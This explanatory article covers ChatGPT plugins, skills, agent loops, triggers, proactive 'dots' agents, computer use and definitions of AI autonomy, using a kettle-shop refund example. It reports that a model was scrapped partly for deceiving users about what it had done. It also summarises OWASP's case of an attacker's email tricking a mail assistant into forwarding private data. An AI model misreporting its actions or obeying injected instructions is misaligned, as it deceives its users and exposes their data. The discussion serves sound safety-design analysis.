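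OpenAI built on its competitor's standard when it introduced apps in ChatGPT in October 2025. These apps could show maps, forms and other interactive elements inside a conversation. According to *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI opened an app directory that December and required developers to include their MCP connection details with each submission. Users could call an app by typing its name after an @ sign or picking it from a menu. To sell physical goods, a developer could send customers from ChatGPT to its own website. The kettle shop's app, for example, could have helped someone choose a kettle and then sent them to the shop's website to pay.

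OpenAI revived the word "plugin" in March 2026 for its programming assistant Codex. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026) reported that these plugins could combine MCP connections with skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Anthropic had added a similar feature to its programming assistant about five months earlier. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* notes that developers of approved ChatGPT apps could distribute them as Codex plugins, but that the plugins did not yet work in ChatGPT.

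OpenAI joined the two systems on 9 July 2026, when a plugin directory replaced the app directory, according to *ChatGPT Web* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' summary of that day's release notes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) said that ChatGPT would use a plugin when a request seemed to call for it, and that people could still ask for one by name. On 29 September OpenAI announced plugin extensions, which Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, described as full apps inside ChatGPT. A user can open one from the sidebar, work in it and ask ChatGPT for help with what is on the screen. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by then (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), so a developer's potential audience was far larger than the group from the waiting list who first tried plugins in 2023.

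Custom GPTs replaced the first plugins and are now being replaced by new plugins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for GPTs in affected business workspaces, and OpenAI offers a way to convert them into plugins.

### What a plugin contains now

In OpenAI's current terms, an app connects ChatGPT to a service such as Slack, and a plugin is a package that can contain apps, skills or both. The changes since 2023 are considerable:

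| | ChatGPT plugin in 2023 | ChatGPT plugin in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to a service | One API, described in a specification | One or more apps, or none |
| Instructions for the model | A short description and the API's documentation | Skills that can explain a whole task, as well as descriptions of the tools |
| When the user chooses it | At the start of a conversation | At installation, after which ChatGPT can use it whenever it seems relevant |
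| What the user sees | Replies in the chat | Replies, and in some plugins forms, panels and file editors |
| Where it works | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, Codex or both, depending on the plugin |

Skills are the largest change in what a developer writes. The 2023 manifest told the model what a service did. A skill can also tell it how the shop wants the job done:

> Look up the order before you reply. If the item arrived broken, offer a replacement first. Do not tell the customer that we have paid a refund until the payment provider confirms it.

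An employee could write this in a few minutes, and it covers cases that would take many fixed rules, but it is less reliable than a fixed rule. In the refund workflow, a program compared the amount with the order record every time, regardless of what the model had generated. A skill only adds text to the model's context. The model will usually follow that text but might not, as when ChatGPT kept trying the command that Willison's description forbade.

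Neither a skill nor a plugin gives a model access to anything by itself. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), each user normally signs in to the outside service and agrees to specific permissions. OpenAI's software stores the credentials and attaches them to requests. They never enter the model's context, so the model cannot reveal them. With the Zendesk plugin, released in September 2026, an employee connects their own Zendesk account, and ChatGPT can then read the support tickets and customer histories that employee is allowed to see, and prepare replies. Someone at the kettle shop who isn't allowed to issue refunds does not gain that ability by installing a plugin, but an employee who can refund any order may be giving ChatGPT the ability to do the same, subject to the permission settings.

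Some plugins can only read data. OpenAI's plugin for Epic, a system that hospitals use for patient records, lets authorised staff ask about a patient's chart but not change it. The Apple Messages plugin can search and send texts, and by default the user must approve each message and its recipients.

The information these plugins fetch is more current than it used to be. Until 2026, ChatGPT also had connections that copied an organisation's files into a searchable index and updated it every hour. The index can make searching easier, but a copy made at two o'clock will not include a refund recorded at ten past. OpenAI ended these connections for individual users in August and for whole organisations by mid-October, and directed organisations to apps that fetch content on request.

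Plugins have also begun to work across companies' products. Agent Plugins 1.0, an open format from August 2026, specifies a folder with a manifest, a place for skills and a file of MCP settings. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) reports that representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed the format together. The manifest needs only a version and a name, because the skills and the MCP server now hold the descriptions that the 2023 manifest contained. The shop could write its refund plugin once and use it in several products.

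Codex plugins can include hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments, such as before each tool call. The shop could use a hook to compare every refund with the order record, as its old workflow did. But version 1.0 of the format covers only skills and MCP connections, because products do not yet share a standard for how hooks should behave or be secured. A developer can put hooks in a folder meant for one product, but other products will ignore it. If the shop moved its plugin to one of those products, the model would still have the instructions and the connection to the payment provider, but the hook that checks the refund amount would not run.

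## Agents that choose their own steps and start without a prompt

One lookup was enough to answer the employee's question about whether order 4417 had cost £40. Settling the customer's complaint takes several actions, and the right next action often depends on the result of the last. An agent therefore runs the model again after every result, so the model's output determines each step.

### The agent loop

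An agent starts with a goal and some tools. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. It may then continue, change course, ask a question or stop. In simplified form:

```
context = goal + instructions + descriptions of the tools

repeat at most 20 times:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context

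    if output is a final answer:
        show it and stop
    if output is a question for the user:
        wait for the reply and add it to context
    if output is a tool call:
        if the action needs approval, wait for a yes or no
        run the tool, unless the answer is no
        add the result, or the refusal, to context

tell a person that 20 rounds were not enough
```

These lines contain nothing specific to refunds or kettles, so the same loop could book a flight or repair a program. It doesn't need a separate line for changing course, because an unexpected result goes into the context and the model can then generate a different call.

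Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" at each step, such as the reply to a tool call. Otherwise the model would continue from its own guess about what had happened.

Suppose the kettle shop gives an agent four tools for looking up orders, looking up the returns policy, emailing customers and paying refunds. Its instructions require customers who report a breakage to send a photo. Its goal is to deal with the email about order 4417.

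| Round | The model's output | What the software adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4417 | A kettle, £40 paid, delivered nine days ago, nothing refunded, no photo on file |
| 2 | Email the customer to ask for a photo | The email has gone; two days later, a reply with a photo of a cracked kettle |
| 3 | Look up the policy on breakages | Full refund if the customer reports the damage within 30 days |
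| 4 | Refund £40 on order 4417 | The payment provider confirms the payment |
| 5 | "I have refunded £40 for the broken kettle." | Nothing, because the loop stops |

The model doesn't run during the two days between the email and the reply. The software saves the context and runs the model again when the reply arrives.

If the customer had replied that the problem was only the lid and asked for a new one, the model could have checked the policy on spare parts and passed the request to an employee. The shop's fixed workflow had no branch for that. But the loop doesn't require the model to look up the policy in round 3, so it could have paid the refund as soon as the photo arrived.

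The limit of 20 rounds stops the agent if it gets stuck, for example by repeating a call that keeps failing. Anthropic says developers commonly set such a limit to keep control, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. If the model looks up order 4471 by mistake in round 1, it may write to the wrong customer in round 2, and every later result will be about the wrong order.

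Some of these mistakes are easier to prevent in the tools than in the instructions. When Anthropic built an agent to fix software, the model kept making errors with file locations given relative to the current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require the full location, and the errors stopped. The company spent more time on this agent's tools than on its prompt. The kettle shop could similarly make its refund tool require both the order number and the customer's surname, and block the refund if they don't match.

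### Telling agents from workflows

People use the word "agent" for very different systems. Some of Anthropic's customers used it for fully autonomous systems that run for long periods, and others used it for programs that follow predefined steps. Anthropic calls all of these agentic systems but distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

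Willison welcomed this in a blog post also titled *Building effective agents*. His main complaint about the term "agent" was that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition. The software teacher Matt Pocock, in *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, also found it clarifying, but wrote that the difference "still feels to me like a gradient".

Workflows and agents can handle the same task, so the task doesn't show which kind of system is in use. Anthropic describes a workflow that sorts customer emails, including refund requests, into separate processes, but it also recommends agents for customer support, where they can issue refunds. A more useful test is to ask what would determine the next action if one result had come out differently. The system is a workflow at that point if a rule someone wrote beforehand would determine it, and is behaving as an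 agent if the model's next output would.

By this test, the shop's refund process is a workflow with one model-chosen branch, because a fixed rule determines what follows a failed order lookup. The shop could make it more like an agent by showing the model the order record and letting it choose between a refund, a replacement and a request for a photo. That choice would depend on an earlier result, but the shop's rules would determine what happens next, so the process would still be a workflow with one agent-like step.

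If the loop were limited to three rounds, the kettle agent would look up the order, write to the customer, check the policy and then stop without paying. With four tools, there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences of three actions. The shop could list them all, but it couldn't predict which one a given email would produce or what the model would write to the customer. The limit restricts how far the agent can get, but the model still chooses every step. With a limit of one round, the system would no longer be an agent, because the model would have no earlier result to use.

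An agent can also call a fixed workflow as one of its tools, as in Microsoft's suggested design for refunds. The model decides whether and when to start the refund, and the shop's rules determine everything between that call and the payment. The system as a whole is an agent, because the model picks what to do next after the workflow returns its result. But anyone judging how much could go wrong needs to look at the model and the workflow separately.

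Some of Anthropic's categories are harder to place. In one workflow, a model writes a draft, another model criticises it, and the cycle repeats until the draft is good enough. The feedback loop always follows the same order of steps. In another, a central model splits a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. Anthropic counts this as a workflow even though nobody defined the parts in advance. The code fixes the sequence of splitting, delegating and combining, while the model determines most of what happens within it. Pocock's gradient fits this case better than a sharp line does. The distinction still works for most practical purposes if people apply it to each decision and not just to the product's name.

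A workflow is probably the better choice for the kettle shop's ordinary breakages, because the steps are predictable when a customer has a photo of the broken kettle and a recent order. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works and to save agents for open-ended problems, where they can't predict how many steps a task will need.

### What starts the work

All of this concerns what happens once the work has begun. Something also has to begin it, and there are several possibilities:

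| What starts the work | In the kettle shop | Who or what identified the task |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | An employee types "Deal with the email about order 4417" | The employee, at that moment |
| A schedule | Every morning at eight, an agent goes through unanswered complaints | Whoever set the schedule |
| An event | A customer's email arrives and an agent starts on it | Whoever chose which emails should count |
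| The system itself | An agent notices that one courier has broken six kettles this week and drafts a claim | The model, working from a general goal |

Whether a system starts work without a prompt is independent of whether it chooses its own steps. The shop's nightly rule for returned goods starts by itself but never chooses a step, while a chat agent may choose forty steps in a row after someone types a request.

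In July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that can use connected apps and files and produce finished documents. It came with scheduled tasks, which OpenAI says can run once, repeat on a schedule or trigger, or monitor for changes. Companies can also set up shared agents, and Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reports that teams can schedule them or place them in Slack to respond to incoming requests.

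An event-triggered task runs when something happens in a connected app. According to OpenAI, supported events include a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, and activity on a pull request, which is a proposed change to code on GitHub. The trigger works like one in conventional automation software, but an agent responds to it, so the user can describe what should happen in ordinary language without listing the steps. Since late September 2026, supported plugins have also been able to send events through MCP, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. If the shop's payment provider offered such a plugin, a failed refund could start a task.

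Like plugins in a conversation, these tasks can use only what the connected account's permissions allow. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. When someone shares a task, the recipient gets a separate copy that uses their own accounts and permissions.

Suppose the kettle email arrives at eleven at night and the shop requires approval for emails and payments. The agent can look up the order, find that there is no photo and write a message asking for one, but the message waits until an employee approves it at nine the next morning. The customer gets an answer no sooner than if the employee had written it after arriving at work. The shop does save the employee's time, since the lookup and the draft are ready. To answer the customer at night, the shop would have to let the agent send some emails without approval.

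Event triggers also let outsiders start the agent. Only an employee can prompt it, but anyone who knows the shop's email address can start it by sending a message. The sender decides when the task runs and supplies part of the text that the model reads.

### Assistants that find their own work

A language model runs only when a program starts it. Unlike scheduled tasks, products that OpenAI calls proactive can do work the user hasn't specified. Software can do this by adding an outer loop around the agent loop. The outer loop runs the model at intervals, or whenever connected data changes, and gives it the user's goals, the latest information and an instruction to look for useful work. Most of these runs may not propose a task. When one does, the software starts the agent loop with that task as the goal.

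*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a step towards agents that start without a prompt. Pulse did research on its own and presented personalised updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. If it misjudged what someone wanted, they could ignore the irrelevant update.

Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, can also act. The announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". A dot belongs to one user, who gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. It keeps working between conversations. Organisations can also have specialist dots. At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, and each had its own cloud computer. The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that they can work around the clock and connect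 to more than 4,000 apps.

At first, OpenAI offered dots only to adults on its more expensive Pro and Business Premium plans, though Enterprise customers could switch on a test version. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release was limited because dots need a lot of computing power and OpenAI wanted to learn how people would use them. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost, saying it had made them more efficient. It also opened them to Pro users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, nine weeks after the Enterprise launch.

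OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot may do without being asked. It can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or spot a clash in a volunteer rota. At work, it can find a possible customer overnight, or notice that talks on a deal have stalled and draft a message to restart them. In another example, the dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts the refund request only "once you approve". The kettle shop may therefore start to receive refund requests from customers who would not have thought to ask.

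In these examples, the dot mostly reads, searches and drafts by itself, and asks before it spends money or makes a claim in the user's name. It also needs approval to sign in to a website with a saved password. A user can tell it to draft emails and wait for approval before sending them. Some write actions don't need approval, though. OpenAI also describes dots that update a software team's list of reported bugs, and users can allow a dot to do more on its own.

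OpenAI says that since the launch, dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, but still check before important actions. Fewer repeated questions would be welcome, but it becomes more important that the dot interprets earlier permissions correctly. If the owner of the kettle shop approves one refund on Monday by saying "yes, just pay these", the dot has to decide on Tuesday whether "these" includes a refund for a dented toaster.

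OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. A dot that sends text messages can text only its own user. For purchases, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet to some users in the United States in November. According to *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of OpenAI's release notes, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The dot never receives the real card number. Approval alone doesn't confirm an order, so OpenAI advises users to look for the merchant's confirmation.

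Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer tried a dot before the launch. According to a summary of Newton's report, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. To help with an insurance form, it found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. Newton found it highly capable. This was one journalist's limited test, but the insurance form is a good example of work that suits an agent, because nobody could have listed the necessary documents in advance.

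The same summary shows why work between conversations needs a reliable record. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Someone watching an agent might notice that it never sent an email, but someone who was asleep has to rely on the agent's account or check the mailbox. In December OpenAI added an Activity view, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* describes as showing what a dot is working on, what it has done and what it is monitoring. How much this helps depends on whether the entries come from records of tool calls or from the model's own summaries.

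Other companies offer similar products. Shipper compares dots to OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Muse, and *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presents dots as OpenAI's rival to Muse, Meta's consumer agent. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn more when Muse buys more, which would give it a financial incentive to have Muse suggest purchases.

### Acting through the screen

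Plugins cover only services whose developers have built a connection. Suppose the shop orders its replacement kettles from a supplier with an old website and no API. An agent can still use the site through computer use, which means operating software through its screen, as a person does. The software takes a picture of the screen and adds it to the model's context. The model generates a tool call such as this one:

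```json
{
  "function": "click",
  "arguments": { "x": 812, "y": 440 }
}
```

The software clicks at that point and takes a new picture, and the model continues from there. This is the same agent loop with a mouse and keyboard as its tools. It usually takes more rounds than using a plugin, because filling in an order form may take a dozen clicks but only one API request.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product that worked this way on its own virtual computer. It asked for permission before consequential actions, and the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra set a new frontier in computer and browser use. 9to5Mac reports that with this model, ChatGPT can also operate a person's own computer in the background while the person works. Dots use their cloud computers for websites that have no plugin, and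 users can follow along in the conversation.

Computer use makes it harder to tell what an action will do. When a model calls a function named `pay_refund`, a simple program can recognise that money is about to move and ask for approval. A click at position 812, 440 might open a menu or order 200 kettles, depending on what is on the screen. An approval check therefore has to interpret the page first, and that interpretation can be wrong. Computer use also widens the range of possible actions. A plugin offers only the functions its developer chose, while a browser signed in to the supplier's website allows anything the shop's account can do there, including changing the delivery address.

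Unlike robotic process automation bots, which repeat fixed steps, an agent looks at the page afresh each time, so it is more likely to find a button that has moved. Record & Replay, a Mac feature that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes introduced in June 2026, combines the two approaches. A person demonstrates a task once, and the software turns the demonstration into a skill that the agent can reuse through the screen, a browser, plugins or a combination of these. For example, an employee could show it how to order a replacement kettle instead of writing out the steps. The employee sets the sequence, as in a workflow, but no program forces the agent to follow it. If the kettle is out of stock, a fixed-step bot would probably stop with an error, whereas the agent might wait, report the problem or order a different kettle.

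## Whether plugins make a model more autonomous

A common claim is that plugins and other tools make a language model more autonomous. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, has a section headed "Frontier AI models can be augmented with tools to make them more autonomous". The kettle shop example shows why people think so. An employee who has only a chat program must personally look up order 4417 and send the reply, whereas ChatGPT's software can do both with the right plugins.

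The text under that heading, though, attributes much of the added autonomy to scaffolding, which runs the model step by step in an agent loop. ChatGPT can use a plugin without such a loop by making one lookup and then answering, while a model running in a loop may have no tool more powerful than a calculator.

### Autonomy, agency and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy, agency and capability, which people often confuse when they claim that plugins make a model more autonomous. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. Its agency is its capacity to form and carry out an intention to act. The paper uses "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts the action, so that the word can apply to software. In practice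 an agent's tools limit its agency, because it can't act without the means to do so. Its capability is how well it performs on tests.

Their example of the difference between agency and autonomy is an agent that can call a calculator but can't browse the web. It runs continuously in the background of someone's application and does large numbers of calculations unsupervised, so it has little agency but a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Capability is separate from both, since developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple task unsupervised.

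Other recent work also distinguishes tool use from autonomy. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has one entry for an agent's "action space", meaning its tools, permissions and reachable systems, and another for autonomy, meaning how independently it acts without human intervention. Lassiter and Bent discuss tool use under an agent's interaction with its environment and treat autonomy as a separate dimension. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* treats a degree of autonomy and the use of tools as separate parts of the definition of an agent.

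### The argument against the claim

With these definitions, the case against the common claim is short:

1. A system's autonomy is the extent to which it operates without its user's involvement.
2. A plugin adds to the actions the system can take.
3. Adding possible actions does not by itself remove any of the user's involvement.
4. Therefore a plugin does not by itself make the system more autonomous. What it increases is agency.

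Premise 2 needs a small qualification. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that a new tool adds agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish in the task at hand. A second plugin for looking up the same orders would add no agency. But people mostly install plugins to do something new, so the argument still holds.

The calculator agent gives premise 3 less support than it may seem to. It shows that agency and autonomy don't always go together, but a particular change could still increase both. Heavier cars aren't always faster, for example, yet fitting a bigger engine can make a car both heavier and faster. Installing a plugin could likewise increase both agency and autonomy.

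### The work a plugin saves

With only a chat program, the kettle shop's employee has to find the order record, paste it into the chat, read the draft, copy it into an email and send it. All of these steps are human involvement in the ordinary sense. Safin and Balta describe almost the same arrangement, in which a person supplies a document's text and transfers the output to another system by hand, and they place it at the low end of both agency and autonomy. With a plugin for the order records, the employee no longer has to find and paste the record, and an email plugin can remove the need to copy and send the draft.

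The autonomy measure Feng and colleagues propose also counts against premise 3. An assessor first runs the agent on some tasks without help. If it fails, a standby user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions and then helping more in each round until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level of autonomy. Suppose the task is to find out whether the shop has refunded order 4417. A model without plugins will fail alone, however capable it is, because the answer is in neither its training data nor its context. With a lookup plugin, it can pass alone, so its measured autonomy goes up even though nobody has changed the rules for when it must consult its user.

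A defender of the argument can answer that this comparison changes the job. Once prompted, a chat program writes the draft without help, and the employee who then sends the email is doing a different job, which the program never had. The plugin gives the system that extra job without making it any more independent in writing.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they consider different tasks. An email plugin can greatly change the user's involvement in answering a customer, though not in drafting the reply. The shop installed the plugin to get customers answered, so that seems the better task to judge by, and for that task premise 3 is misleading. The premise is still literally true because it includes the words "by itself", and some software still has to run the model's call without waiting for anyone. With OpenAI's function calling, for example, a developer could write a program that displays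 each call to an employee, who then does the work by hand. The model would have a new function to call, but the employee would be spared very little work.

A plugin can even increase the user's involvement by enabling actions that the agent must ask permission to take. For example, a chat program would ask whether it may send an email only if it were connected to a mailbox. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, and that developers should have to renew the certificate when they add tools. Their example is a tool that can manipulate a database, which gives the agent new occasions to seek approval.

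### Control over what the program does

Premise 1 is a definition that not everyone uses. Lassiter and Bent quote two companies' definitions of an agent. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is close to the idea of an uninvolved user. Under Anthropic's definition, models direct their own work, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". If autonomy is this kind of control, a model that picks its tools and fills in their arguments has gained some autonomy.

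Such choices can matter. In Willison's test, the model's query ranked Datasette plugins by user stars, in effect defining "popular" as most starred. It could have used another measure, such as downloads, if the database held that data.

How much control a model gains depends on the plugin. If a plugin has one function with no arguments, and the software calls it on every message, the model has nothing to choose. If a plugin accepts any database query, the model has a lot to choose. Most plugins are somewhere in between, so this objection to the argument is usually right, though sometimes the model gains only a little control.

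The autonomy that plugins add is also control over means, since the employee still decided that the customer should get an answer. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts an agent as autonomous only if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals. Under this definition, a self-driving car that never needs help on the road is still not autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Likewise, none of the shop's plugins would affect the system's autonomy as long as someone at the shop can override it. This definition is useful for discussing runaway systems, but it makes nearly every product on sale equally non-autonomous, so it can't help a shop choose between two of them.

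The objections about saved work and about control are compatible. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), following 2013 work by Bradshaw and colleagues, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on self-sufficiency, self-directedness and the setting, among other things. A plugin may increase self-sufficiency without increasing self-directedness, or the reverse. A system becomes more self-sufficient when it no longer needs someone to paste in the order record, and more self-directed when it picks its own search terms.

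### Three plugins in the kettle shop

Suppose the employee asks a chat program to answer the customer whose kettle is broken. The program starts with no connections, and the shop tries adding one plugin at a time. The table compares each version with the original.

| Plugin | By the argument against the claim | By the work saved | By the model's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search of the order records | No change: the employee still asks for the reply, reads it and sends it | More autonomous: nobody has to find and paste the record | Slightly more: the model picks what to search for |
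| Email that asks each time | No change: the employee decides on every message | Slightly more: clicking "yes" is quicker than copying and sending | Slightly more: the model picks the recipient and wording, but the employee can refuse |
| Email that never asks | More autonomous, because nobody approves the message | Much more: the employee does nothing after the request | More: the model's output determines what the customer receives |

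On every understanding of autonomy considered here, the email plugin that never asks for approval makes the system more autonomous than either the bare chat program or the email plugin that asks. Every plugin in the table also adds agency on all of these understandings. They differ on whether the search plugin adds any autonomy, and on whether the email plugin that asks adds a little or none.

The two email plugins are the best evidence against the claim that plugins make a model more autonomous. Both offer the same action, so the difference in autonomy between them can only come from the approval step. But comparing the plugin that needs no approval with no plugin at all supports the claim. The chat program had no approval step to switch off. Once the shop installed the plugin, emails that an employee used to send began to go out without anyone seeing them first. This required both the connection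 to the mailbox and the absence of an approval step, so neither alone explains the result.

Safin and Balta describe a system for a public-sector organisation that wanted to sort incoming documents, summarise them and email each one to the right department. The developers added an email tool, which let the system act on documents as well as read them. They considered having a specialist review every classification before the email went out. Because the classifiers had become more accurate, the developers expected few enough misdirected items to leave that review out of the working version, and only items with a low confidence score now go to a specialist. The email tool is the same with or without the review, but leaving the review out made the system more autonomous.

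The organisation could tolerate this partly because the emails go to people who can notice a misdirected document and correct the mistake, whereas the kettle shop's customers may simply believe the emails they receive.

A read-only tool can also belong to a very autonomous system. In another of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor watches for exceptions. The shop's search plugin runs only when an employee types a request. Much of the difference between the two systems comes from what starts the work, which does not vary in the table.

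### Power and permission

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also separate autonomy from what a system can affect. They describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, and it depends on how much the agent can change there and how consequential the environment is. They contrast, for example, a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Goal complexity is how involved the agent's goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They note that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings.

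Plugins that take write actions clearly add efficacy. The search plugin's effect is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign no efficacy to a system that can only observe, while Safin and Balta count read-only access to outside sources as an increase in agency. However, a chat program does more than observe because it can affect the world through the people who read its answers, as Air Canada's did. Access to accurate order records could make those answers more influential.

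Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one step above ChatGPT-3.5 without them on both autonomy and efficacy. This isn't clear evidence for the common claim that plugins make a model more autonomous, because Claude is also the better model at reasoning. They base its autonomy rating on its ability to carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, which requires a loop as well as tools. A fair test would compare the same model with and without a plugin, under the same supervision.

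Autonomy is sometimes connected to the range of actions open to an agent. In that sense, plugins make a system more autonomous by definition, but the claim then only means that plugins let a system do more things, which nobody disputes.

A system may also have abilities that its owners don't let it use freely. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 paper from ExxonMobil by Zheng, Dong and colleagues, distinguishes what an agent is technically able to do from how much autonomy an organisation permits it. Companies already treat employees this way, in that someone able to make a decision alone may still need a manager's approval. In the paper's framework, an agent's ability sets the upper limit on its autonomy, and the organisation may permit less after considering risk, reversibility and accountability.

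The paper describes two systems in use. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, diagnoses the cause and starts a job to fill them. It could do this from a general request such as "find and fix data gaps", but a badly chosen job could corrupt other data, so a person approves the consequential actions. The company could also have it recommend repairs and leave people to carry them out, without reassessing its abilities. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is in a well.

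Zheng and colleagues count tool calling as part of capability, so their term includes some of what Feng and colleagues call agency. In their framework, a plugin could raise the limit on the autonomy an organisation might allow, but the level the organisation has chosen would stay the same until someone changed it. The examples are the company's own assessments, without error rates. They show that an organisation can hold an agent below its limit, but they do not measure how much harm this prevents.

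Keeping these terms apart affects which remedy a developer chooses. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security organisation, describes an assistant that summarises a person's incoming mail through a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into forwarding private information from the inbox. The developer could choose a plugin that can't send mail, sign in to the mail service with read-only permission, or require the user to press "send" on every message. Either of the first two changes removes a power the assistant never needed, while the third leaves that power in place but reduces the assistant's autonomy. The kettle shop's agent does need to email customers, so the shop would have to require approval before each message is sent, or use a similar check.

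OWASP calls the whole problem "excessive agency" and lists too much autonomy as one of its causes, so its terms don't quite match Feng and colleagues' either. Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026).

### The most the claim can support

Strictly, a plugin doesn't make a model more autonomous, because it changes the system around the model and leaves the model itself the same. The common claim is defensible if it refers to systems and particular tasks, because a plugin can let a system finish alone a task that previously needed the user's help. If the software also acts without waiting for approval, the system is more autonomous at that task under every definition here except the one that requires nobody to have authority over its goals. If the software asks first, or the plugin only fetches information,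 the claim holds only if saving the user some copying or choosing search terms counts as autonomy.

None of this justifies ranking products by how many plugins they have. An assistant with forty plugins that asks for approval before every action would need far more of an employee's time than the calculator agent, which has one tool and never asks.

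## Scales of autonomy compared on the same systems

Researchers have proposed several numbered scales that could rank products by autonomy better than a count of plugins does. Lassiter and Bent group these scales by whether they are based on how much of the work the system can do, the system's role, or the user's role. The choice of scale matters because a product can be at the bottom of one and the top of another.

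### The user's role

Feng and colleagues rank agents by what the user does. They argue that developers choose an agent's level, and to show this they describe one imaginary agent five times. It has the same model, tools and computer each time, and the same request, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared. The kettle shop's agent could also work at any of the five levels with the same model and tools:

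| Level and user's role | Controls the user must have | The kettle agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Planning the work, and starting or approving each action | The employee works through the complaint and asks the agent to look up the order, then to word a reply |
| 2, collaborator | A way to take over the agent's work or hand work to it, and a shared view of progress | The agent looks up the order and drafts a reply, which the employee rewrites before paying the refund personally |
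| 3, consultant | A way to give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no | The agent handles the complaint but asks whether this customer should get a refund or a replacement |
| 4, approver | A yes or no on important actions, and a choice of which actions need one | The agent decides on a refund and asks before paying it |
| 5, observer | An emergency off switch | The agent pays the refund, and the employee can read about it in the log |

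At level 1 of the research example, the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine. At level 2, the user and the agent divide the work. The user edits the agent's plan, gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports this and the user decides to skip it.

At level 3 the agent does most of the planning. The user can pause it or ask for changes, but may not be able to edit its work directly. At level 4 the agent asks yes-or-no questions instead of open ones. For example, before writing up the research, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent would already have chosen bullet points with references and would only ask the user to confirm.

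At level 5, the user's only means of involvement is the off switch. If the kettle agent paid refunds without asking but would stop when an employee typed "not that one", it would accept too much input for level 5 and wouldn't ask for the approvals that level 4 requires. It fits better on a four-step OECD scale, reproduced by Lassiter and Bent, as "human-on-the-loop", the term for a system that acts on its own unless someone steps in to stop it.

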